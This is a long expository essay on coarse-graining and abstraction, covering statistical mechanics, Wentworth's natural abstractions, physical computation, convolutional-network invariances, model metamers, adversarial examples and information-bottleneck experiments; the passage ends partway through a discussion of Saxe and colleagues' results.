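The philosopher of physics David Wallace calls a density forwards-compatible with a projection when this condition holds. Philosophers often draw the condition as a square, with horizontal arrows for the passage of time and upward arrows for discarding detail. The square commutes if both paths from the exact starting state lead to the same final coarse state.

A Markov chain with three states shows when this works. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Suppose we merge states 1 and 2 into a single state M. If the system moves to state 3 with probability 0.3 from either state, then the merged chain is well defined, because the probability of moving from M to state 3 is 0.3 regardless of which of the two states the system is in.

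Now suppose that state 1 moves to state 3 with probability 0.3 and state 2 moves to state 3 with probability 0.6. The chance of leaving M is 0.3 if the system is certainly in state 1, 0.6 if it is certainly in state 2, and 0.45 if the two are equally likely. The merged chain is not well defined because M has no single probability of leaving.

The table shows both chains starting from an even split between states 1 and 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, a system that does not move to state 3 stays where it is, and one that reaches state 3 never leaves. Discarding the detail at each step means splitting M's probability evenly between states 1 and 2 again.

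| Steps | Probability of M, both leave at 0.3 | Probability of M, 0.3 and 0.6, detail discarded at the end | Probability of M, 0.3 and 0.6, detail discarded at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.325 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.204 | 0.166 |

Both methods give the same numbers for the first chain, but for the second they disagree from the second step on. The system leaves M faster from state 2 than from state 1, so the longer it has stayed in M, the more likely it is to be in state 1. The chance of leaving M therefore falls from 0.45 to 0.41 and then to 0.37. Predicting the next step requires knowing how long the system has been in M, which is the dependence on history in Zwanzig's exact equation.

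If states 1 and 2 became equally likely again before each step, the chance of leaving M would stay at 0.45 and the merged chain would work. The assumption about a gas's relaxation time is similar, in that it requires the discarded detail to lose its influence quickly compared with the changes that the coarse description tracks.

### When the discarded detail matters later

Nuclei in a magnetic field behave like small magnets that rotate around the direction of the field. If they start in step, they produce a combined signal, which fades as small differences in speed put them out of step. A coarse description that includes only this signal is then the same as it would be for nuclei pointing in random directions. But in 1950 Erwin Hahn showed that a radio pulse can bring the nuclei back into step, so that they emit an echo of the original signal. The echo depends on correlations between the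 nuclei that the coarse description leaves out.

Some physicists and philosophers reject coarse-graining altogether because of the spin echo. Robertson replies that the density in this experiment is not forwards-compatible, so we shouldn't expect a coarse equation to work for it. The same is true of ink after someone reverses the momentum of every molecule. The ink looks as evenly spread as before, but it will gather back into a drop. No coarse equation of this kind holds forever either, because a closed system eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting state.

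This reply defends the method but doesn't explain why such cases are rare. Robertson answers that "nature is kind", meaning that the discarded detail usually doesn't matter. Wallace adds the condition that the starting state must be simple, meaning that one can specify it without describing it as the later state of something else. Spread-out ink with every momentum reversed is not simple in this sense.

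If physicists apply the condition at the start of an experiment, the same reasoning run backwards in time implies that entropy was also higher before the experiment. Wallace therefore applies the condition to the beginning of the universe, which is controversial. Robertson accepts that her defence of coarse-graining does not explain where the direction of time ultimately comes from. Physicists choose to discard detail when calculating forwards but not backwards, so they build the direction into the calculation themselves.

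### Omission and distortion

Robertson holds that a defence of coarse-graining has to answer two separate questions, why it is legitimate to coarse-grain at all and why we should choose one projection over another. The usual answer to both is that instruments have limited precision. On this view, the cells should be as small as the smallest differences we can measure, and averaging within each cell is harmless because we could not detect the differences it removes.

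She argues that limited precision is neither sufficient nor necessary. Some groupings match what we can observe but do not lead to an autonomous equation. Physicists who derive these equations never look up a microscope's resolution, so a better microscope is unlikely to change their choice of projection.

Robertson answers the first question by arguing that coarse-graining is abstraction, which omits information, rather than idealisation, which introduces a deliberate falsehood. Adding friction to the model of a frictionless plane makes it more accurate, whereas adding ρ_ir back to a coarse-grained description only returns the original equation for all the particles and loses the equation for diffusion. She treats the averaged density as a new variable that describes only how full each cell is, which it does correctly, so it need not count as false for spreading the probability evenly across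 each cell when the real density is in threads.

A description that omits detail is useful when what it keeps is enough to predict what happens next. The centre of mass of a kicked football obeys Newton's equations, so we can predict its path without tracking the molecules in the ball. Replacing the positions and masses of all the people in Cambridge with their centre of mass is the same mathematical operation and an equally valid abstraction, but the only way to find out where that centre of mass will go next is to follow every person and average again.

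Robertson's answer to the second question is therefore that a projection is a good choice if it leads to an autonomous equation that succeeds in practice. Physicists can use this criterion to test a proposed projection, but it gives them no method for finding one. She agrees with Jos Uffink, another philosopher of physics, that finding one is an art.

### Whether the irreversibility is an illusion or a human choice

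Robertson argues that the rise in coarse-grained entropy does not depend on repeated averaging. This is a reply to the objection that the irreversibility is illusory because each round of averaging moves the density a little further from the correct one and adds a little entropy, making the rise an accumulation of small errors. Robertson points out that one can let the density evolve under the exact law and average only once, at whatever time one wants to inspect. For a forwards-compatible density, the coarse-grained entropy is still higher at later times. In the 16-spot example, it rose from 2 bits to 4 although the averaging never interfered with the shuffle.

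The other objection is that coarse-graining is human-centred. No law of physics determines the size of the cells, so the entropy seems to depend on a human decision in a way that mass and energy do not. Robertson replies that people can choose any projection, but whether it is autonomous, meaning that the relevant part evolves independently of the rest, is a fact about the system.

She does concede that which description is useful depends on one's purposes, and that people can find patterns only in quantities they can measure and manipulate. A creature small enough to handle individual gas molecules might not regard the second law of thermodynamics, by which entropy does not decrease, as an obvious regularity. There may even be regularities in the movement of Cambridge's centre of mass that humans cannot notice. But in her view this is true of every science, so it is no special reason to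 distrust statistical mechanics.

The concession is needed because more than one description can be autonomous. In the three-state chain, putting all the states into one class gives an autonomous description in which nothing ever changes, and keeping all three apart is autonomous too. Robertson's requirement of successful irreversible equations rules out such extremes in statistical mechanics, but it can still leave several good descriptions of the same gas, and someone then has to choose between them by specifying what they want to predict.

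Te Vrugt examines her criterion in the more general version of Zwanzig's method that many physicists now use. In that version, the criterion amounts to choosing conserved quantities, such as energy, together with variables that describe a broken symmetry, such as the direction in which a magnet is magnetised. But te Vrugt also argues that physicists sometimes coarse-grain only because human observers can't measure some details, and that this is also justified. If so, autonomy is not the only good reason for choosing a projection.

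### Generalised autonomy

In the pigeon example, Woodward's conditional irrelevance concerned a cause and a single outcome. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, extends the idea to dynamics and to scientific laws. Let b be a detailed fact, B the coarse fact that it underlies, and A another coarse fact, such as the state of the system a moment later. Then A is autonomous from b, given B, when

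P(A | b) > P(A), and

P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B)

The first condition means that the detail matters on its own. The second is conditional irrelevance, stated in probabilities and required to hold only approximately. In the three-state chain, let B be "the system is in M" and A be "it moves to state 3 next". If states 1 and 2 each move to state 3 with probability 0.3, then once we know the system is in M, learning that it is in state 1 doesn't change the probability of A. If the probabilities are instead 0.3 for state 1 and 0.6 for state 2, and the system is equally likely to be in either, learning that it is in state 1 lowers the probability of A from 0.45 to 0.3, so the second condition fails.

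Robertson uses this to explain why psychologists can ignore quantum gravity even though everything they study consists of physical particles. On her account, the other sciences' independence from physics is real but partial. Many philosophers had assumed that either physics is entirely irrelevant to these sciences or their independence is only apparent, perhaps because we can't do the calculations. Robertson's kind of independence remains even when a science's laws can be derived from physics. For example, Zwanzig's method derives the coarse equation from the exact law, but the irrelevant detail is still irrelevant.

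The approximate equality allows for exceptions. In the Game of Life, a grid on which each cell turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on, a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally at a steady speed. One can predict its later position from its earlier one without looking at individual cells, unless debris hits the glider and destroys it. Grids with debris in the glider's path are therefore exceptions to the coarse rule. Robertson proposes excluding them by stating background conditions, such as a time limit or a restriction on the starting state. Stating these conditions may require looking closely at the detail.

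She therefore attributes autonomy to particular facts rather than to whole sciences. Evolutionary biology can explain why European robins migrate without mentioning quantum mechanics, but explaining how they navigate requires quantum mechanics.

### Information that survives at a distance

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes a different way to decide which details to keep. In *Public Static* he starts, as Millidge does, from a summary that can still answer certain queries about the original system. He notes that this is too permissive, because anything counts as an abstraction if we can pick the queries it answers. He therefore allows only queries about things that are far away.

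"Far away" means that many other variables lie in between and that these are noisy. The noise wipes out most of the fine detail, and an abstraction f(X) of some part X of the world has to keep only what gets through:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far from X

An astronomer who predicts the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at such distances only a star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass matter. On a computer chip, components a few microns from a wire depend on whether it carries a 0 or a 1, but not on whether its voltage is 0.01 or 0.02 volts. For a whole system, distant parts must be statistically independent of each other once we know their summaries.

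Wentworth allows a summary to fail under some interventions. For example, equations for fluid flow would fail if someone pushed all the molecules in a small region into one corner of it. He suggests that an intervention on the coarse variable should pick at random from the detailed states compatible with it. In Woodward's terms, the detail is then irrelevant within a normal range, but not in every case.

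Distance is supposed to make the choice of abstraction less arbitrary, because many different observers interact with an object from far away and the same limited information reaches all of them. This is one reason for Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that a wide range of systems that learn about the world, including people and neural networks, arrive at roughly the same abstractions. Wentworth also proposes that natural abstractions consist of information that many parts of a system share. For example, one can work out a rotating gear's speed from any small patch of it, but not the exact motion of an atom on the other side.

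His main early result, the telephone theorem, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the first variable can only decrease or stay the same along the chain, as it does through the layers of a neural network. Since it cannot fall below zero, it must level off. The information that remains in the limit passes from one variable to the next without loss.

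The theorem only partly supports the hypothesis. It does not show that the surviving information is small enough to be a useful summary, and Wentworth has accepted that he once overstated this. It also applies only in the limit of infinite distance, whereas most useful abstractions work at moderate distances. The gear's speed matters to someone standing next to the machine but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth agrees that the theory has to cover finite distances.

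A harder problem is that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a wall, the position of one gives information about the position of the other. But one can also describe the same pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and these two numbers may give no information about each other. Wentworth replies that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours variables that each describe one small region. But physicists use centres of mass all the time, and it is not clear how to exclude them in a principled way.

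Information can also be present but inaccessible. An encrypted file contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone without the key. Likewise, two networks could contain the same information about the world in forms that nobody can translate into each other, and they would not share an abstraction in any practical sense. Wentworth agrees with this objection too. As of 2023, he had run only simple checks of his ideas on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and the hypothesis still lacked a major experimental test.

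### When a physical system computes

The commuting diagram also appears in attempts to say which physical systems are computers. Dehghani (2026) asks this about physical reservoirs and neuromorphic devices in *Autonomous Physical Computation*. A reservoir is a material or circuit with complicated internal dynamics. Engineers feed signals into it and train a separate readout to extract an answer from its state. Neuromorphic devices are hardware modelled on the nervous system. Many of these systems have memory, but Dehghani argues that memory alone is not computation.

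The first requirement is that the system's physical changes correspond to steps in an abstract process. Let F be the physical change over one step, Π the coarse-graining that assigns an abstract state to each physical state, and G the abstract rule. The system implements G when

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x))

for every physical state x in the relevant range. Such a rule G exists only if any two physical states with the same abstract state always lead to the same next abstract state. This is the condition for merging states of a Markov chain, in a version without probabilities.

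Dehghani also requires robustness. The physical states for different symbols must be far enough apart that noise cannot blur them together, and the system must reach the correct next group of states with high probability. This is meant to exclude arbitrary labels. A thrown rock is not a computer just because an observer can always match its successive positions to the steps of some calculation afterwards.

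The second requirement, which Dehghani calls closure, is that the system itself selects its next operation:

x_{n+1} = F_{C(y_n)}(x_n)

Here y_n is a readout state inside the system, and C(y_n) is the operation it triggers. Dehghani calls a system that meets both requirements an autonomous computer. Robertson uses the word differently. Her autonomy concerns whether a coarse description can do without the detail, so it belongs with the first requirement.

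The main test case is a droplet that bounces on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce makes waves that fade slowly, and their slope pushes the droplet sideways, so its past path affects where it goes next. In 2016 Stéphane Perrard, Emmanuel Fort and Yves Couder reported that shifting the timing of the bounce by half a cycle made the droplet retrace its path. Its new waves cancelled the old ones along the way, which erased the record of its path. They described the system as a wave-based Turing machine, after Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer.

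Dehghani accepts that the droplet writes, stores, reads and erases information, but not that it is an autonomous computer. The experiment did not identify a set of robust symbols with rules for moving between them, and the experimenters triggered the erasure from outside. Dehghani proposes closing the loop with a detector that shifts the timing whenever the wave energy passes a threshold, but nobody has yet reported building one. An ordinary reservoir computer is not autonomous either, for the same reason, if its readout gives the user an answer but does not affect what the reservoir does next.

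A system can satisfy closure without being powerful. For example, a device that switches between two operations at every step satisfies it but computes nothing of interest. The criterion can be used to check a proposed coarse-graining, but it doesn't help find the right one.

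## Images and sounds that a classifier treats as the same

Physicists choose which details to drop when they coarse-grain a gas, but nobody makes that choice for a network that learns to recognise objects from labelled photographs. Its training has to produce general categories from particular examples, and philosophers argued about how a mind could do this long before computers existed.

In 1690 John Locke, who held that all ideas come from experience, described how hard it is to form a general idea of a triangle. Every triangle is equilateral, isosceles or scalene, but the general idea has to cover them all, so Locke concluded that it must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked him for this, because nobody can picture a triangle with contradictory properties. Berkeley and David Hume thought that people instead reason about particular triangles and let these stand for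 the rest. This requires a way to pick suitable examples and ignore their peculiarities, which Hume could only attribute to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, used mainly for images and sound, can form general categories and produce examples of them. He calls this process transformational abstraction. It relies on three operations that the network repeats over many layers.

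### Convolution, rectification and pooling

Convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the nearby pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to an edge responds to it anywhere in the image. Rectification then replaces every negative sum with zero, and max-pooling divides the results into windows and keeps only the largest number in each.

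For example, a filter applied to a row of five pixels might subtract each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its right. The result is positive wherever the row gets brighter from left to right. The table shows what happens to seven rows if each pooling window is two numbers wide.

| Brightness of the pixels | After the filter | After rectification | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
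| 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 3, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 2, 5, 8, 8, 8 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 5, 5, 2, 2, 2 | 0, −3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first two rows contain the same edge in different positions. Their activations are (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0), and pooling turns both into (3, 0). In the third row, the edge has moved one more pixel, into the second window, and the result is (0, 3). Pooling discards the edge's position within a window but preserves which window the edge is in. A second round of pooling would turn both (3, 0) and (0, 3) into 3, and all three rows would then share a class.

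The other rows show mergers unrelated to position. The fourth row is brighter overall than the first, but the filter records only differences. The fifth contains two edges, and max-pooling can't distinguish two equal edges in a window from one. The sixth gets darker from left to right, and rectification makes its output identical to that of the plain row below it. A real layer merges far less because it has many filters. For instance, a second filter with the opposite signs would separate the last two rows.

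The design came from biology. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "simple" cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and "complex" cells that respond to it over a range of places. Kunihiko Fukushima imitated this in 1979 with the Neocognitron, an early deep network that alternated convolution with averaging over windows. Later anatomical work did not find separate wiring patterns for the two kinds of cell, so Buckner offers convolutional networks as a model of the brain's general method, not its wiring.

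### Transformational abstraction

A photo of a cat from the front can be more similar, pixel by pixel, to a photo of a dog from the front than to a photo of the same cat from behind. Computer vision researchers call differences such as position, size and rotation "nuisance variation", because they make almost every category harder to recognise. Buckner explains how networks handle it with a comparison borrowed from the neuroscientist James DiCarlo and his colleagues. If every possible image is a point in a space, the images of cats are like one sheet of paper and the images of dogs like another, and nuisance variation has crumpled the two sheets together into a ball. Each layer of the network unfolds them a little, until a simple boundary can separate cats from dogs.

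On this reading, Locke's general idea of a triangle is a region in the unfolded space. The region contains points for equilateral and scalene triangles, but it isn't a picture of a triangle and so has no contradictory properties. Buckner defines one representation as more abstract than another, for a given range of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in those tasks. His main example is the chair, which Rodney Brooks had used in 1991 to illustrate what computer vision could not do. When Buckner wrote, convolutional networks found 50 to 70% of the chairs in a standard collection of everyday photographs, where chairs were the hardest of 20 categories.

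Buckner runs the transformations in reverse to solve Hume's problem. Max-pooling can't be undone exactly, since (3, 0) does not show which row of pixels it came from. But researchers can train another network to fill in likely details, and have generated pictures of new chairs from many angles this way. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on Buckner's later book, objects that this explains less than it seems to. Generating a picture of a bell from the category "bell" does not explain how the thought of a bell leads to the thought of food, which Hume also has to explain.

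Buckner also cites a 2016 finding by Hong and colleagues that information about nuisance variables is most accessible in a network's deepest layers. This is consistent with the rule that later layers can't recover what earlier ones have merged, because information that was present all along can become easier to read. But it does mean that unfolding differs from merging. A network can gather all triangles into one region without giving any two of them the same activations. Buckner's account requires unfolding but leaves open which inputs a given layer has merged.

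### Searching for inputs that a layer has merged

Metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart because they produce the same response at some stage of the sensory system, such as two different mixtures of light that look the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They constructed images and sounds that give a network almost the same activations as a natural image or sound, then tested whether people could recognise them.

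To make a metamer of, say, a photograph of a bear, they ran the photograph through a trained network and recorded all the activations A at one layer. They then ran an image of random noise through the network, recorded its activations A′ at the same layer, and calculated the mismatch

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where the double bars denote the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow in space. Next they worked out how each pixel of the noise affects the mismatch and changed all the pixels slightly to reduce it. They repeated this 24,000 times without altering the network's weights. This is the same kind of procedure as training, except that it adjusts the input.

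If the match were perfect, the photograph and the metamer would be in the same equivalence class at that layer and every later one, including the one that outputs the label. Earlier layers could still distinguish them, and usually did. Because each layer can merge inputs that earlier layers kept distinct, metamers from later layers can differ more from the original. In networks with residual connections, Feather and colleagues matched only at points where all the branches rejoin.

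The matches were close but not perfect, so Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original. It also had to match the original better, on three separate measures, than any of a million random pairs of natural stimuli matched each other.

This method requires no guess about what the network ignores. An experimenter who suspects that a network ignores position can shift the object and check, but nobody would think to test most of the patterns that the search finds. These patterns cannot be treated as a fair sample of the class, because the search starts from noise and may reach some members more often than others. A noise-like metamer therefore shows that the class contains such images, but not how common they are.

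### What people and other networks recognised

In the image experiments, people saw a picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, chair or truck. In the sound experiments, they heard a two-second clip and typed the word spoken in the middle, choosing from a list of 793. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time for images and 0.1% for words. In an earlier laboratory version of the tasks, people correctly identified about 89% of natural images and 86% of natural speech clips, and the online participants did about as well or better.

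Feather and colleagues asked people to recognise stimuli rather than judge whether two stimuli looked identical, because people can notice many differences that don't affect what an object is. A network trained only to name objects could ignore the exact shade of a bear's fur and still pass this test. It fails if it treats an image of a bear as the same as one that people no longer recognise as a bear.

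People could recognise metamers from the early layers of most of the networks, and these closely resembled the originals. Recognition declined from layer to layer and was close to guessing at the last ones. This happened in all ten standard image networks, including five trained on larger collections of images, and in both sound networks. Many of the late metamers looked or sounded like noise, and people's wrong answers to the late image metamers showed no reliable pattern. The networks labelled the metamers as accurately as the natural stimuli, which the method guarantees.

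Feather and colleagues tested several possible explanations. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results, so the labels are not the cause. Image networks tend to rely on texture more than shape, but training that reduces this tendency did not make the metamers easier to recognise. Restricting the search to smooth images helped somewhat, but the metamers were still much harder to recognise than natural images.

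Adversarial training made more difference. Researchers can often change a network's label for an image by altering the pixels too slightly for people to notice. In adversarial training, they generate these altered images, called adversarial examples, throughout training and teach the network to give them the original label. Metamers from image networks trained this way were easier for people to recognise in every case, though those from late layers remained harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. For sound, most versions of adversarial training helped, and altering the network's internal representation of sound frequencies worked better than altering the raw waveform.

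It isn't clear why adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, those that resisted adversarial examples better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of the image network AlexNet were equally resistant, but people found one version's metamers much easier to recognise. That version blurred its activations slightly before discarding some of them, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones.

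Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers generated from a standard network's late layers were mostly as unrecognisable to other networks as to people. Across layers and networks, the metamers that other networks recognised more often were also the ones people recognised more often. The networks had learned the same task but treated different inputs as the same, so much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network and not required by the task. People might have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can yet run this search on a brain. *MAME* (2025) instead explores human metamers using feedback from observers as they look at the images.

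If the unrecognisable metamers come from peculiarities of individual networks, then an image that matches the original in several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because it keeps every distinction that any of those networks preserves. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by rotating through a group of networks, adjusting an image for a few steps on each. They matched layers 20, 50 and 80% of the way through each network, then tested whether about 25 other networks recognised the results. With groups of convolutional networks, recognition held up even at the late layers. They report average rates of 48, 55 and 42% for the three depths, whereas late metamers had scored below 20% in most of their earlier experiments.

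Groups of vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, did worse. After adversarial training, their metamers looked natural, but other networks still often failed to recognise them. So a metamer can look natural without keeping the information that identifies the object. Lukas and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are closer to human vision, but they tested the metamers on other networks rather than on people, and networks with similar designs may share some peculiarities. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links.

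### Merging too much and distinguishing too much

Adversarial examples and unrecognisable metamers are opposite mistakes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define both by comparing the network's label D(x) with the label o(x) from an "oracle", which is usually a person. For an original image x and an altered image x*:

- in an adversarial example, o(x*) = o(x) but D(x*) ≠ D(x), so the network distinguishes what people merge;
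- in a case of excessive invariance, o(x*) ≠ o(x) but D(x*) = D(x), so the network merges what people distinguish.

A network that makes both mistakes has a partition that is neither coarser nor finer than the human one. If the alteration can be of any size, the same image can be an example of both. Suppose people call an image a dog and the network calls it a cat. Altering a correctly labelled dog image to produce it changes only the network's label, while altering a correctly labelled cat image to produce it changes only the human label. For final labels, excessive invariance with no limit on the size of the alteration is therefore ordinary misclassification. It is a stronger finding when the original and altered images match at an earlier layer or in all of the network's output scores.

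Jacobsen and colleagues built a network for which they could make different images with exactly the same scores. The network turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, and no two images give the same list. It uses 1,000 of these numbers as scores for 1,000 categories and ignores the rest, so it discards distinctions between images only in this last step. The researchers combined the 1,000 scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's scores. The network's error rate of 29.5% was similar to that of standard networks at the time, and an approximate version of the method also worked on a standard network.

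"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" traces the problem to the usual measure of error in training, which rewards a network for using enough information to get the label right but not for using all the relevant information. To demonstrate this, the researchers added a clue to pictures of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the picture revealed the digit. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture. At test time, they removed the pixel or shuffled the textures.

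| Network | Training | Error on training pictures | Error with the pixel removed | Error with textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | usual | 0% | 74% | 88% |
| Invertible | usual | under 0.2% | 57% | 74% |
| Invertible | with a second classifier | about 0.5% or less | 35% | 60% |

The second classifier in the last row learns to predict the digit from the numbers that the network does not use. The network is trained to make this classifier fail, so it learns to put information about the digit into the numbers it does use. This training reduced the errors but left many.

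As in the four-bit task, which details are unnecessary depends on the range of inputs. The extra pixel is enough to determine the label in the training pictures, so the network's invariance to the digit's shape is excessive only for a wider set of pictures, where the pixel may be missing.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that making a network resist small changes to an image can make it more likely to miss changes that matter to people. Researchers usually define "small" by a simple measure, such as the largest change to any pixel, but this does not correspond to how people judge similarity. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a network that keeps its label for every change of that size will still label the picture a 3.

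Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was proven to keep its correct label on 87% of test digits when every pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They then edited digits by hand within this limit, and people labelled 88% of the edited images as a different digit from the original. The network's label matched people's on only 12% of the hand-edited images. When an automated procedure made the edits, the labels matched on 60%.

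These results are compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training brings networks closer to people, because the two experiments examine different parts of the class. Feather and colleagues started from noise and searched for images that match a photograph's activations at a whole layer, while Tramèr and colleagues looked at the final labels of digits close to the original. Adversarial training could remove noise-like images from a class while adding nearby images that people label differently. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same problem to affect photographs eventually, but in 2020 no network for photographs was resistant enough to show it.

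### Whether it is fair to use synthetic stimuli

A network's designers may reply that nobody trained it on noise. If its behaviour is defined on photographs, then how it groups other images doesn't show which distinctions between photographs it has dropped. Buckner responds similarly to adversarial examples, limiting his account to natural conditions and to broad patterns of judgement that different people and other mammals share. Feather and colleagues also accept that many different functions fit the same training data, which helps explain why networks that agree on natural images disagree on others.

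The reply is right that the noise-like metamers do not show that a network confuses any two photographs. But they are evidence against the stronger claim that the network has learned the invariances of human perception, because a network with those invariances would not put a photograph of a bear in the same class as noise.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that training and test images are often a cleaned-up selection, and that people agree on labels for many images that would never appear among them, such as their edited digits. But they count a case as excessive invariance only if people give the altered image a different label. Many of the late metamers would not qualify, because people can't label them. The objection is therefore strongest against metamers that look like noise, and weakest against edited digits and pictures with one pixel removed.

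Jacobsen and colleagues tested a network on an artificial task in which each input is a point on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on. The network reached 100% accuracy, but they could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. The points they reached on the outer sphere are legitimate inputs, and the correct answer for them doesn't depend on human opinion. Such points must be rare, or the accuracy test would have found some.

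Unnatural inputs also matter in practice. Engineers may want to clean up a noisy recording by adjusting it until it produces the desired activations in a network. This search can reach inputs unlike any in the training data, and Feather and colleagues warn that network invariances people don't share are likely to spoil the result.

Similar mergers occur with ordinary inputs. CLIP, a 2021 model that represents pictures and captions in a shared space, is part of several systems that generate images from text. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* describes a 2023 program that searches a large collection of sentences for pairs with different meanings but very similar CLIP representations. It paired "table with few cups" with "table with many cups", and "cup to the left of bowl" with "cup not to the left of bowl". These differences in meaning change which picture is correct. The representations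 are not identical, so a later stage could still in principle separate them. In another test, CLIP matched pictures to phrases like "red cube" more than 92% of the time. For phrases like "cube behind cylinder", it was right on 27% of the training examples and on none of the new combinations.

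## Experiments on whether training makes networks discard information

A metamer is evidence that a network merges one particular pair of inputs, but it doesn't show how much the network discards overall or whether training makes it discard more. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that a good network should approximate a minimal sufficient statistic, which implies that training should remove nearly all information that doesn't help with the task. Since 2017, researchers have tested this by estimating how much information each layer holds as training goes on. They have disagreed about both the results and what they were measuring.

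### Mutual information and the bottleneck

The entropy of a variable T, in bits, is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of the value t. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 3 bits for eight equally likely values. The mutual information between X and T is the amount by which learning T reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;T) also equals H(T) − H(T|X). If a network computes T from X with no randomness, H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T).

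In these terms, a summary T of the input is sufficient for an answer Y if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), and minimal if one can also compute it from every other sufficient summary. These conditions are strict, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe the information bottleneck as a way of relaxing them. One looks for the T that keeps I(X;T) as small as possible while I(T;Y) stays above some threshold. In practice, researchers usually minimise

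I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how many bits about the input a bit about the answer is worth.

Suppose X is a whole number from 0 to 7, with all eight equally likely, and Y is whether X is odd or even. The last column of the table gives the objective for β = 2, and lower values are better.

| Classes that T distinguishes | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| all eight numbers (a copy) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
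| {0, 2}, {4, 6}, {1, 3}, {5, 7} | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| {0, 2, 4, 6}, {1, 3, 5, 7} | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| one class for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copy, the four classes that respect parity and the odd-even grouping are all sufficient. The odd-even grouping is the coarsest of them, and it has the lowest objective for any β above 1. If β is below 1, keeping a bit about the answer raises the objective overall, so merging everything is best. The pairs of neighbouring numbers keep 2 bits about the input but nothing about the answer, so you can't tell from I(X;T) alone whether a network has kept the right distinctions.

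### Two phases of training

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked both quantities through training. Their network sorted the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary inputs into two categories. It had five hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units. Each hidden unit used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and is almost flat at both ends.

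To estimate the information in a layer, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. They could then count how often each combination of bins occurred with each input and each label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers gained information about both the input and the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They argued that this loss explains why networks generalise, or do well on examples they were not trained on.

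They also proposed that the loss of information is caused by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which calculates each change to the weights from a small random sample of the examples. Early in training, the samples mostly agree on which way the weights should move. Once errors are small, the differences between samples dominate and the weights move mostly at random. On this theory, the random movement erases information the network does not need for predicting the labels. If so, ordinary training would make a network's partition of its inputs coarser, even though the measure of error rewards only correct answers.

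### What the bins measured

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with rectification (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero, information about the input rose in the rectified layers instead of falling. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and with other methods of estimating the information.

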